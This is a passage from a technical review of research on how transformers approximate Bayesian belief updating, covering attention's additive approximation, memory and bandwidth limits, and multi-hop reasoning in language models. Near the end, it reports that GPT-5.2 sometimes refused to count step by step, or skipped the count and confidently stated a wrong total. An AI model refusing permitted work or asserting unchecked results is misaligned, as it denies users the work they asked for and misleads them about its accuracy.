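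Another of their processes, Random-Random-XOR, repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if those two differ. An observer who starts in the middle doesn't know which bits are random. Many of the 36 possible belief states lead to the same prediction for the next bit, so a network could merge them without predicting that bit any less accurately. The trained network kept them apart. Distances between its activations matched distances between belief states closely (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-bit predictions poorly (0.31). The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all layers.

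As Shai and colleagues acknowledge, this shows that the activations contain belief states but not how the network computes them.

### Bayes multiplies and attention adds

In a hidden Markov model, Bayes' rule updates a belief in two steps. Let $b_{t-1}(i)$ be the belief in state *i* before the new symbol $z_t$, and let $T_{ij}$ be the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*. Then

$$b_t(j)\;\propto\;\Pr(z_t\mid j)\sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ij}.$$

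The sum allows for a possible move between states, and the multiplication accounts for the new symbol. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. Each update depends on the result of the previous one.

An attention layer processes all positions at once, and its output is a weighted sum of value vectors. In the first layer, each value vector depends on only one symbol and its position. But under Bayes' rule, the effect of a symbol depends on the current belief, which depends on all the earlier symbols.

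If the hidden state never changed, the layer could compute the update exactly by adding log-likelihoods, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. But accounting for a possible move between states requires averaging probabilities, and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Adding works for the new symbol if the network stores logarithms, and for the possible move if it stores probabilities, but neither choice works for both.

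Piotrowski and colleagues therefore proposed an additive approximation, which they call constrained belief updating:

$$\tilde b_d=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\Big[\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)-\pi\Big].$$

Here $S_d$ is the current hidden state and π is the belief before any symbols. Each bracket is the change in belief that one symbol would cause if it were the only evidence. The formula adds these changes and leaves out interactions between symbols.

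If every symbol is weak evidence, the approximation is nearly exact. Bayes' rule then multiplies a state's probability by factors close to 1, such as 1.02 and 1.03. Their product is 1.0506, and adding the two changes to 1 gives 1.05.

### A run of identical symbols

Mess3 has three hidden states and three symbols. Each state emits its most likely symbol with probability α and each of the other two with probability (1 − α)/2. At every step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability *x*.

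When *x* is at most 1/3, there is an equivalent way to describe the moves. With probability 1 − 3*x* the state stays as it is, and otherwise the process picks one of the three states at random, possibly the same one. Evidence about the state *n* steps ago is useful only if no random pick has happened since, which has probability

$$(1-3x)^n .$$

The predicted attention weight on a symbol is multiplied by 1 − 3*x* for each step back. With *x* = 0.15, a symbol one step back should get 55% of the weight it would have if it were current, a symbol two steps back 30%, and one three steps back 17%. The factor 1 − 3*x* is an eigenvalue of *T*, and each step shrinks any departure from equal beliefs by this factor.

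Suppose α is 0.6 and the same symbol keeps appearing. The table compares the exact belief in the state that favours this symbol with the belief from the additive formula.

| Identical symbols so far | Exact belief | Additive belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 73.5% | 74.7% |
| 3 | 78.8% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 80.8% | 87.2% |
| Very many | 81.8% | 92.6% |

The additive formula overcounts repeated evidence. Each new symbol adds 26.7 percentage points to the belief, however high it already is. Under Bayes' rule, a symbol adds less once the belief is high. Late in a long run, the possible move lowers the exact belief to 60% and the next symbol raises it back to 81.8%, a gain of only 21.8 points.

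The distortion is much smaller for mixed evidence. After one symbol favouring state A and then one favouring state B, the exact belief in B is 51% and the additive belief is 53%. The two differ more when a symbol breaks a long run of the other symbol. If many A symbols precede a single B symbol, Bayes' rule gives A and B 43% each, while the additive formula gives A 53% and B 44%.

With stronger evidence, the additive "belief" can stop being a valid probability. If α is 0.7 and *x* is still 0.15, it reaches 115% after a long run.

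Piotrowski and colleagues also print a shorter version of the formula for Mess3. It averages over the previous state without accounting for how likely each state was to produce the symbol. The two versions differ only in scale, but the shorter one gives 52% after one symbol instead of 60%. The table uses the version that agrees with Bayes' rule for a single symbol.

The scale doesn't affect the test, because activations have no natural units and the analyst has to fit a linear map before comparing them with probabilities. The testable forecast is how far a very long run moves the activations from the centre, relative to a single symbol. This ratio should be 2.22 under the additive formula and 1.82 under Bayes' rule.

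The overcounting also depends on how much weight the layer gives older symbols. Neighbouring symbols usually come from the same hidden state, so their evidence overlaps, and an additive rule can allow for this by giving older symbols less weight. In the example, the additive rule with the smallest squared error would multiply a symbol's weight by about 0.47 at each step instead of 0.55. After a long run, the resulting belief would level off at about 81%, almost exactly the right answer. Attention could implement this rule just as easily. The architecture therefore restricts the layer to some sum, but predicting 92.6% also requires an assumption about which sum training will produce.

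### What the trained networks showed

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate one-layer transformer on about 15 million symbols for each of many combinations of α and *x*. They then fed in every possible sequence of up to ten symbols and recorded the residual stream after attention and after the MLP.

The activations after attention formed a different fractal from the one that exact beliefs form. It closely matched the additive formula when α was between 0.2 and 0.6. The value vectors fell into three groups, one for each symbol, each pointing towards a corner of the belief triangle. The attention weights hardly depended on which symbols appeared. With *x* = 0.15, they shrank with distance *n* roughly as 0.55ⁿ, the pattern for uncorrected addition.

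Attention weights add up to one, so if every copy of a symbol had the same value vector, a run of two copies would produce the same attention output as a run of twenty. The theory predicts that each position's value vector is inversely proportional to the weight it gets from the next position. The second position divides its attention between only two symbols, so it gives the first a large weight, and the first value vector should be short. The networks did have a short first value vector. This lets an average behave like a growing sum, because as a run gets longer, the short first vector loses weight and the output moves closer to its limit.

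The fit weakened gradually when α was below 0.2 or above 0.6. The symbols carry no information at α = 1/3, so the theory worked best where the evidence was fairly weak, which is also where adding is closest to multiplying. The formula also gave the wrong sign for the symbol embeddings (the vectors that enter the layer) at the first two positions, and Piotrowski and colleagues do not know why.

According to the paper, the team first observed the decay in the attention weights, took it as a clue that attention was implementing the additive formula, and then derived the detailed relations among attention weights, value vectors and embeddings. The decay was therefore partly explained after the fact, so the derived relations were a stricter test.

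### When one head is not enough

If *x* is above 1/3, the hidden state is more likely to move to any given other state than to stay, and the eigenvalue 1 − 3*x* is negative. At *x* = 0.5, the state changes at every step. With α = 0.6, a symbol then raises the belief in its favoured state from 33% to 60%. One step after it appears, the same symbol is evidence against that state and lowers the belief to 20%. Two steps after it appears, it is evidence for that state again, and the belief is 40%.

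A single attention head can't reproduce this alternation. Its attention weights are never negative, and a symbol has the same value vector for every later position that attends to it, so the symbol must push every later belief in the same direction. The residual stream already carries the current symbol, so a layer with one head could count the current symbol in favour and the previous one against, but it couldn't count the one before that in favour again. Two heads with opposite value vectors can reproduce the alternation if one attends to symbols at even distances and the other to symbols at odd distances.

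Piotrowski and colleagues found both results in trained networks. Networks with one head only partly reproduced the belief triangle and made worse predictions. In networks with two heads, the value vectors pointed in opposite directions and the combined weights alternated as the theory required. One layer with two heads was enough to predict well at every setting they tried.

This is the clearest success of the approach, because it connects an architectural feature (the number of heads) and a property of the data (the sign of an eigenvalue) to worse predictions. The theory identifies the condition for failure but not how much accuracy the network will lose. It also does not prove that one head must fail, because a large enough MLP could in principle recover the original sequence from attention's blended output and calculate the right belief from it.

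### How the MLP repairs the distortion

The overcounting mostly disappears before the network makes a prediction. In the trained networks, the MLP that follows attention transformed the additive fractal into nearly the exact one. For the run of identical symbols, this would mean lowering 82.7% to 78.8% and 92.6% to 81.8%. Piotrowski and colleagues could not fully describe the transformation mathematically.

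Most of the confirmed predictions are therefore about the network's internal states, and its outputs show little sign of overcounting. The failure with one head does appear in the outputs, because the MLP in those networks did not make up for what attention had lost.

Like ignoring the first mammogram in the screening example, this error would hardly affect the training loss, even without a repair. After a very long run, the exact probability that the same symbol appears again is 44.0%, while the additive belief implies 46.4%. The difference adds less than 0.002 bits to the expected loss for that prediction.

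The formula also doesn't apply to every process. In Random-Random-XOR, a single earlier bit gives no information about the current hidden state, so every bracket except the one for the current bit is zero. The additive formula would therefore always give a 50% chance of a 1, even though the two random bits determine the third. The networks that Shai and colleagues trained on this process predicted better than this, so they must have combined earlier bits before using them as evidence.

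### An average that undercounts

In a different task, attention's averaging led to the opposite error. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 tiny transformers on groups of three letters. One letter in each group shows whether a cause is plus or minus. The other two are effects, and each matches the cause with a fixed probability. The letters appear in random order, so the network sometimes sees both effects first and has to infer the cause from them.

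Suppose an effect matches its cause with probability 0.8, and the cause is equally likely to be plus or minus. One "plus" effect makes the cause 80% likely to be plus. Each plus multiplies the odds by four, so two make them 16 to 1, or 94%. The attention layer, however, roughly averaged the two letters, and the average of two pluses is the same as one plus. The activations after attention showed which cause the evidence favored but not how much evidence there was.

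LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size before the network produces its output, restored most of the missing count. The vector was shorter after two letters than after one, so rescaling it enlarged everything in it, including the belief. For the kinds of groups used in training, the result was close to the correct posterior.

Each network also had one set of letters for which it was never trained to infer the cause from both effects. In these cases the vector shrank only 67% as much as usual, and the network put too little weight on the second piece of evidence. This error did reach the output. The researchers traced it to many small misalignments between parts of the network, and no theory had predicted its size.

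Feder and Urbanke describe another way for an averaging layer to represent a count. To predict what follows the current symbol, a head can attend to earlier copies of that symbol and average what followed them. If the sequence begins with a start token, the head can also give that token some weight. The start token's share falls as the number of matches rises, so the MLP can recover the count from it. The count matters because two out of two matches followed by the same symbol should produce a less extreme prediction than twenty out of twenty. The Mess3 networks had no start token, but their short first value vector had a similar effect.

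So an analyst cannot predict whether a network will overcount or undercount just from knowing that its attention weights add up to one. In these examples, the direction of the error depended on the task and on how the rest of the network learned to recover the count.

### Keeping separate beliefs about separate parts

A network that modelled ordinary text in this way would need beliefs about many things at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five small processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into one stream of tokens. Nothing in the tokens revealed that there were five processes. A belief about every combination of states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need two each, or ten in total. The separate beliefs lose no information if the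 processes are independent given the tokens.

About eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained transformers' activations, and the transformers represented the five beliefs in nearly perpendicular directions. Wider networks gave much the same result, although they had room for all 242 dimensions.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that separate beliefs were no longer adequate. If a token is very surprising for one part, an ideal observer should now suspect that it is random and discount what it implies about the other four. Separate beliefs can't represent this connection. The networks still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly added dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy.

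This suggests that networks early in training will treat related uncertainties as independent. But the wider networks had enough dimensions to represent the full belief, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain this tendency. Recurrent networks also showed it in part.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to processes that influence each other, such as two agents responding to each other's actions. They proved that an observer can still keep a separate belief about each agent without losing information if the beliefs start independent and the observer sees all the actions. A linear map recovered both beliefs from a small transformer with an R² of at least 0.992.

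The researchers also replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced. The predictions moved about 98% of the way to the Bayesian answer for the substituted belief, although the method did not work for every process. If the observer sees only a simplified record of the actions, separate beliefs about each agent may no longer be enough, and the network may need more dimensions.

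### Beliefs inside large language models

Researchers have looked for belief states in much larger models, but they have not derived how attention should distort belief states in those models. The equations for Mess3 assume a known process and one or two heads. Piotrowski and colleagues note that the details no longer hold if the first layer has many heads, as it does in any large model. The 2025 conference version of *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* extends its analysis to networks with several layers, but it still mainly analyzes a single layer.

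*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest search so far. The researchers gave six open models of up to 9 billion parameters sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had to work out each process from the prompt, and they are unlikely to have seen 30 of the 40 in training because the researchers designed those themselves. Predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters, and the researchers then fitted linear maps from the activations to the exact belief states. At the best layer, the maps had an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

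When the researchers substituted a different belief in the later layers, the models' predictions generally shifted to match it. A random belief did not have this effect. But the R² values probably overstate how much the models have learned. Activations from sequences with little or no memory also gave surprisingly high scores for most of the example processes, and the researchers had chosen processes that the models predicted well.

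For most combinations of model and process, the researchers could extract a better prediction from the activations than the model made, so some of the information inside these larger models never reached the output. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically only as accurate as those of an ideal predictor that remembers the last three to five symbols, although on one process they matched a predictor that remembers eleven. The Mess3 networks, by contrast, had distorted activations but nearly correct outputs.

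*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model may not use a belief that analysts can read from its activations. In Qwen-3-1.7B, the researchers could read the exact belief from the earliest layers. But on a process that required a long memory, replacing the activations in those layers did not change the prediction as expected. In OLMo-2-1B, they could also read the belief, but replacing the activations did not have the expected effect at any layer they tested.

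They conclude that language models do not update a belief one symbol at a time. Across the two kinds of process they examined closely, a prediction based on a short window of recent symbols best explained the models' behaviour. This is compatible with Balcells and colleagues' results, because such a window often comes close to determining the exact belief.

Dai and colleagues also trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on a single hidden Markov model. The transformer learned to add up separate contributions to the prediction from each of the last few symbols, which is closely related to constrained belief updating. The contributions added up to logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities, instead of to the beliefs themselves. This supports the general idea that a single attention layer approximates Bayes' rule with a sum.

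Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of internal features whose activity formed a triangle or tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four states would. It found 13 candidates. If such a shape represents a belief, a position inside it should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group. Five candidates passed at least one version of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

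One of the five groups seemed to track whether a passage was in the first, second or third person. This was the only group Levinson tested by pushing the activations towards a corner and checking whether the text changed as expected. It scored 0.42, against 0.36 for the best random group. He left out the other four because a second model could not recognize enough of their corners from sample text. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Without a known process behind the text, there is no exact belief to compare with the model's, so the method can't yet show whether Gemma overcounts or undercounts anything.

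## How limited memory and communication distort beliefs

Balcells and colleagues studied models in which some of the internal information never reached the predictions. Limited memory can cause this, because a network with a fixed-size memory has to discard part of a long text. Limited communication can also cause it. A transformer keeps a key and a value for every token, but it can bring only a limited amount of that information to the position that produces the answer.

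### Counting what a memory can hold

A recurrent network or a state-space model summarizes everything it has read in a state of fixed size. Suppose the state has three bits and a text gives four unrelated yes/no facts. There are 16 possible texts but only eight states, so some texts must share a state, and the network will answer every later question about those texts identically. The answers given from one state can all be correct for at most one text, so at least eight texts get at least one wrong answer. Across four questions about each of the 16 texts, at least eight of the 64 answers are wrong. No setting of the weights can therefore beat 87.5% accuracy, which the network can reach by storing three facts and guessing the fourth.

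In general, remembering *n* facts that each have *m* equally likely values takes a state of at least

$$B\ge n\log_2 m$$

bits. Real states are much larger than three bits. A state of 128 numbers with 16 bits each has 2,048 bits, enough for 256 facts with 256 possible values each. If a text contains 512 such facts, storing half and guessing the rest gives about 50% accuracy, and by a standard result in information theory no method can exceed 62%.

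By the same argument, a network that has lost a fact will probably fall back on the base rate, which is the best remaining belief under log loss. Suppose 95% of a company's offices close at five and a text lists the hours of every office. If the network loses the entry for an office that stays open late, its best belief is a 95% probability that the office closes at five, even though the text listed a later time. The direction of the error is predictable because forgetting an exception moves the belief towards the general rule.

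A fixed-size state can also keep a fact for too long. A state-space layer adds each new value to a reduced copy of its old state. Suppose a text puts a meeting in room 4 and moves it to room 9 ten tokens later. If the layer keeps 99% of its state at each token and never erases the first entry, room 4 still has 90% as much weight as room 9. A prediction proportional to those weights would give the wrong room a probability of 47%. Later tokens don't change this probability, because both entries fade at the same rate. A layer that learns to erase old entries avoids this error, so the error depends on training as well as on the size of the state.

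### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues compared networks with different kinds of memory on their Bayesian wind tunnels. In each task they can calculate the exact posterior, and the hidden rules are too varied for a network to memorize:

- **Code-breaking.** A random code pairs each of 20 symbols with a different partner. The network sees some of the pairs and predicts the next partner. All unused symbols are equally likely, so the correct probability rises from 1/20 at the start to 1/2 after 18 pairs. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes.
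- **Hidden states.** Each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. A header describes the model's probabilities, and the network has to update its belief after every symbol.
- **Recall.** The network reads a list of 16 pairs, each made of a cue and a target, and then has to give the targets for three of the cues. There are 256 possible targets.
- **Regression.** The network sees six noisy examples of a linear relationship with three inputs and predicts the output for a new input.

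The researchers divide inference into three components and test each with one of the first three tasks. Code-breaking requires accumulating evidence about something fixed. The hidden-state task requires maintaining a belief about a state as it changes, and recall requires retrieving a stored item by its content.

They trained transformers, Mamba models, LSTMs (recurrent networks with gates that control what the state keeps) and MLPs that received the whole sequence at once. In the first two tasks, they measured the average absolute difference in entropy (uncertainty, in bits) between the network's prediction and the exact one.

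| Network | Code-breaking error | Hidden-state error | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 bits | 0.049 bits | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 bits | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 bits | 0.411 bits | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 bits | 0.40 bits | About chance |

The transformer reached perfect recall after 12 passes through the training data, while Mamba had still not reached it after 30. In the regression task, the transformer's prediction diverged from the exact one by about 0.05 bits and the MLP's by 0.32.

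The researchers also tested a transformer on longer hidden-state sequences than it had seen in training. Its error rose from 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 symbols to 0.0125 at 30 and 0.0288 at 50, a nearly 400-fold increase from a very low base. A version without attention in its top two layers did well at 20 symbols, with an error of 0.0016 bits, but its error rose to 0.56 bits at 30 and 1.79 at 50. For comparison, complete uncertainty about five states is 2.32 bits.

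Agarwal and colleagues seem to overstate how strongly the smooth growth of the full transformer's error supports a step-by-step Bayesian update that works at any position. Old evidence usually loses relevance quickly in a randomly generated hidden Markov model, so a network that used only a window of recent symbols could pass the same test.

### Does the three-part split predict failures?

Mamba's difficulty with recall is the best candidate for an error that was predicted in advance. Jelassi and others had already argued in 2024 that state-space models are poor at copying and retrieval because they compress the text into a fixed-size state. Agarwal and colleagues report that Mamba needed 100 times as much training data as a transformer to learn simple copying in that earlier work.

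However, the results suggest that the LSTM failed because of a problem in training, not because its state was too small. Remembering 16 targets takes at least 128 bits, and the networks in this task used vectors of 128 numbers, each of which can hold many bits. (One passage in the paper gives 64 pairs instead of 16, which would raise the minimum to 512 bits.) A network that remembered the 16 targets but not which cue went with each would have scored about 6%. The LSTM scored 0.5%, so it had learned almost nothing about the task.

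The other labels look more like names for the results. Each component has only one main task, so the LSTM's error on hidden states is both the result to be explained and the only evidence that it cannot carry a belief through changes. Merrill and colleagues' permutation experiments also required carrying a belief through changes, but the recurrent network did better than transformers and Mamba, which the split would not have predicted.

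One possible reason is that, in the hidden-state task, the network has to look up the right probabilities in the header before it can update its belief. Using the same hidden Markov model in every sequence would remove the lookup and show whether the LSTM can update its belief without that step.

The table also does not show that Mamba is better than a transformer at tracking hidden states. The transformer with an error of 0.049 bits had 2.7 million parameters. The one with an error of 0.000075 bits had 2.68 million, but the researchers had optimized it for the task. The errors of these two similarly sized transformers differed by a factor of about 650, compared with a factor of two between the transformer and Mamba in the table. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe what each architecture achieved under standard training, not the limits of what it can do.

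The error measure is an absolute difference in entropy, so it also leaves out the information a forecast most needs, which is whether a network was too confident or too unsure. The measure can be zero when the belief is badly wrong, since 90% for state A and 10% for state B has the same entropy as the reverse. The researchers compared full probability distributions for their transformers and found close agreement, but the table's figures for Mamba and the LSTM use only entropy.

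### Why one attention layer cannot join two large sets of facts

A transformer doesn't have to compress the past into a fixed-size state, but the position that gives the answer still has to collect the information it needs through attention. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that this limits what a single layer can compute. In the paper's example, a prompt lists each person's mother, then each mother's profession, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. Answering requires composing two functions, one from people to mothers and one from mothers to professions.

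The proof imagines three people who share the prompt. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the question. The output of an attention head at the question can be written as

$$y=\frac{F+G+X}{F'+G'+X'},$$

where *F* is the weighted sum of the values from Faye's tokens, *F*′ is the sum of their weights before normalization, and the other letters stand for the same quantities from Grace's and Xavier's tokens. In a single layer, the query depends only on the question. Faye can therefore calculate *F* and *F*′ without knowing who John's mother is, and these two quantities are all that the head passes on from her list.

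If each head outputs *d* numbers with *p* bits each, then *H* heads pass on

$$H(d+1)p$$

bits from the whole list of professions. Even if Grace tells Xavier that John's mother is Helen, he still has to find Helen's profession in a message that Faye wrote without knowing that Helen mattered. The message must therefore describe every mother's profession. With *n* mothers and *n* possible professions there are *nⁿ* possible lists, so the message needs *n* log₂ *n* bits. If it has fewer, two different lists produce the same message, and the layer gives a wrong answer for some mother in one of them.

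With 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the message has 12,480 bits, so the proof applies to lists of more than about 1,220 mothers. A random list of 2,000 needs about 21,900 bits, and Peng and colleagues prove that the layer must be wrong at least 14% of the time. The bound is the share of the required bits that don't fit in the message, divided by three, so it never exceeds one third.

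The resulting false belief occurs because the network never combines two facts that it can retrieve separately. The layer might assign high probability to Helen being John's mother and to Helen being a doctor, but its prediction of John's mother's profession may depend on little except how common each profession is in the list.

*Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar limit for a single state-space layer. A second attention layer removes the obstacle in principle, because the first can fetch "Helen" and the second can use that name as its query. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not hold for several layers. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to several layers by treating each as one round of messages, and shows that a network with *L* layers has trouble composing a chain of functions whose length depends on *L*. A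 chain of thought helps as another layer would, because once the model has written "Helen", the next pass can start from that name.

### How many facts language models can join

The bound for one layer implies little about a language model with dozens of layers, but such models do fail to combine facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without a chain of thought, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they sometimes could combine an invented fact with one from their original training. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the number of layers can't be the whole explanation. A network may retrieve some facts only in its late layers, too late to use them in another lookup.

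*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) measured how many facts models can chain together when they must answer immediately. A two-step question might ask which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly and 3.9% of the three-step ones. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34% when given the numbers 1 to 300 as filler text, and 46% and 18% without it. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

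Greenblatt also put all the necessary facts into tables in the prompt, which makes the task very similar to the one in the proof. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two-step and three-step problems correctly, and over 75% of the four-step ones. For this model, retrieving facts from the weights seems to have been harder than combining them.

GPT-6 Astra can do more steps of reasoning without reasoning tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), Subramani gave both models 24 puzzles and allowed no reasoning tokens. In one puzzle, the model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the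 letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right in all 20 attempts and Sol in 30%. When the question described Belgrade as the capital farthest down the Danube, which added a step, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. Subramani estimates that Astra can do roughly four or five steps and Sol two or three, but describes the test as unsystematic.

In another test, models had to track variables through a series of updates without reasoning in text. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports that Astra's accuracy fell to 50% at about four times as many updates as Sol's, and seven times as many as GPT-4's.

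These comparisons can't isolate the effect of Astra's loops, because Astra also differs from earlier models in its training. The loops could help, since a second pass gives a network another chance to retrieve a fact from its early layers. But according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has said that Astra's hidden serial depth is not substantially greater than GPT-4's. If he is right, depth alone would not have predicted the improvement.

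### The bounded-bandwidth model

*Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theory that classifies tasks as easy or hard before any model is tested on them. Its bounded attention prefix oracle cuts the input at an arbitrary point and measures how much information must cross the cut. The earlier part can pass on a summary of *a* bits, computed without access to what follows. The later part can also look up *b* individual tokens from the earlier part. Computation on either side of the cut is unlimited, but the method must work wherever the cut falls.

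A task is easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length, and hard if they have to grow.

| Task | What must cross the cut | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Find the item at a given position | One token | Easy |
| Decide whether two lists are identical | One mismatched token and one bit | Easy |
| Find a number that adds up to zero with the last one | One token | Easy |
| Decide whether there are more ones than zeros | A count of about log₂ *n* bits | Hard |
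| Find two numbers that add up to zero with the last one | An amount that grows almost in proportion to the list | Hard |
| Decide whether a path connects two points in a network | A growing record of which points are connected | Hard |

The hardness proofs have the same structure as the argument about Faye. They fill the earlier part with decoy tokens that use up all *b* lookups, then vary the rest until two different inputs produce the same summary. Some continuation of the text requires different answers for these two inputs, but the model must give both the same answer.

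Schnabel and colleagues tested two sizes each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. The models had to answer immediately, on 100 examples of each task at lengths from 6 to 200. Most did well on the easy tasks at every length. On the three hard tasks, no model beat the 50% expected from random guessing at length 200. With 100 examples, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. The pattern also appeared in more realistic problems. The models were much better at finding the one negative hotel review in a collection than at deciding whether most reviews were positive or at following a variable through a chain of assignments in code.

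Some results did not match the theory. Models did poorly on one version of a task that should have been easy, deciding whether two sets written as strings of bits have an element in common. The researchers attribute this to difficulty in matching positions, which their theory leaves out. In theory, two other tasks should also get harder as the vocabulary grows. A trained model's vocabulary is fixed, so the researchers varied the input length instead, and the measured declines in performance were less pronounced.

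The majority task also exaggerates how often such an error would matter. The longest inputs had 101 of one digit and 100 of the other. A network whose count is typically off by five would be right only 54% of the time on such an input, but almost always right on a split of 120 to 81. The theory doesn't predict which digit the network will tend to choose in a close case.

### Is the bandwidth limit architectural?

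The majority result supports the bandwidth theory because the circuit and sensitivity theories both class the task as easy. But at length 200 the required count fits in eight bits, and a single vector in a large model has tens of thousands, so the models had far more room than they needed. Schnabel and colleagues say they do not know what causes the low "effective bandwidth" and suggest that it might even help models generalize. They infer it from the models' behaviour rather than their dimensions, so it isn't an architectural limit in the strict sense.

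The bandwidth theory also misses some failures. Tracking a ball under five cups takes only three bits at any cut, so the theory predicts success at every length, whereas circuit theory predicts eventual failure. A forecaster should therefore apply both theories and expect success only on tasks that pass both. The two together can still miss a failure, because PARITY passes both but is hard for transformers to learn.

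Whether the theory predicts stale facts depends on how it defines attention. In the basic version, attention has to accept or reject each earlier token without comparing it with the others. If a program has set a variable ten times, all ten lines match, and the *b* that get through may be old ones. Schnabel and colleagues suspect that the basic version can't reliably find the latest match, but have not proved it. A second version ranks tokens by score, as real attention does, and can find the latest match in a single lookup by giving later positions higher scores. The three main hard tasks are hard in both versions.

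### Written reasoning on the same tasks

A two-bit summary and three lookups per step are enough for a model with a chain of thought to solve any problem that a computer can solve, although it may need an enormous number of steps. Schnabel and colleagues found that up to 250 words of reasoning helped the older models only modestly. Without a word limit, the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well on the hard tasks, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens.

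*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) then proved that, under the bandwidth model, the number of written tokens needed for the three hard tasks grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. Composing facts can take far fewer tokens, since following a chain of *k* lookups needs only about *k*, however long the list of facts is.

They tested this on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, with 500 examples at each of six lengths up to 101. With reasoning turned off, accuracy quickly fell to chance on all three tasks, as it had for the older models. This is good evidence for the theory because the labels were already public. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to the length. Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved, but its accuracy on the majority task fell to about 75% on longer inputs,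 despite using thousands of tokens.

The researchers also turned off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and asked it to reason in its answer. On inputs of length 101, about 200 words of reasoning were enough for near-perfect accuracy on the path and number-matching tasks, while 50 or 100 words raised accuracy only part of the way. On the majority task, the model often skipped the count and stated a wrong total, or refused to count step by step. In one example with 25 digits, it wrote that there were 13 ones and 12 zeros and confidently gave the wrong answer. The model did not use the task's simple solution, which needs very little information at each step.

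## Which approximation training selects

A network may not use a solution available to it, as GPT-5.2's skipped counts show. An architecture limits the beliefs a network can compute, but many approximations usually fit within those limits, and training selects one. Predicting the network's errors requires identifying which one.

### Two predictors for the same draws

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues studied this selection in small transformers in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). They drew a fixed set of tasks from a broad distribution and trained each network only on that set. In the urn version, each task is an urn with its own mix of 8 to 16 kinds of ball. The network receives balls drawn from one urn, with each ball put back before the next draw, and predicts the next ball.

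Two Bayesian predictors are natural candidates for what the network learns. The memorizing predictor assumes that the balls come from one of the training urns. It weights each urn by how well that urn explains the draws, then averages the urns' forecasts. The generalizing predictor assumes that every possible mix is equally likely, so the probability of a ball of kind *k* is

$$\frac{n_k+1}{n+m},$$

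where $n_k$ counts the balls of that kind so far, *n* counts all the draws and *m* is the number of kinds. (The paper's formula leaves *m* out of the denominator.)

Suppose there are only two kinds of ball and two training urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 30%. The table gives each predictor's probability that the next ball is red.

| Draws so far | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
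|---|---|---|
| 1 red | 66% | 67% |
| 10 red | 80% | 92% |
| 5 red, 5 blue | 40% | 50% |
| 50 red, 50 blue | 30% | 50% |

Both predictors apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they start from different priors. If the balls come from a training urn, the memorizing predictor gives the ideal answer. If they come from a new urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls, its belief gets worse as evidence accumulates, because it converges on the 30% urn, the better-fitting of its two wrong hypotheses. A network that has learned this predictor will be systematically wrong about new urns, however many layers it has.

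The other two tasks offer the same choice. In the regression task, the network receives inputs and outputs related by hidden weights, plus some noise. The memorizing predictor averages over the sets of weights used in training, while the generalizing predictor performs ridge regression, a standard method that works for any weights. In the classification task, the network must label a noisy copy of an item that appeared earlier in the sequence. It can compare the copy with items it has memorized or with the labelled items in the sequence.

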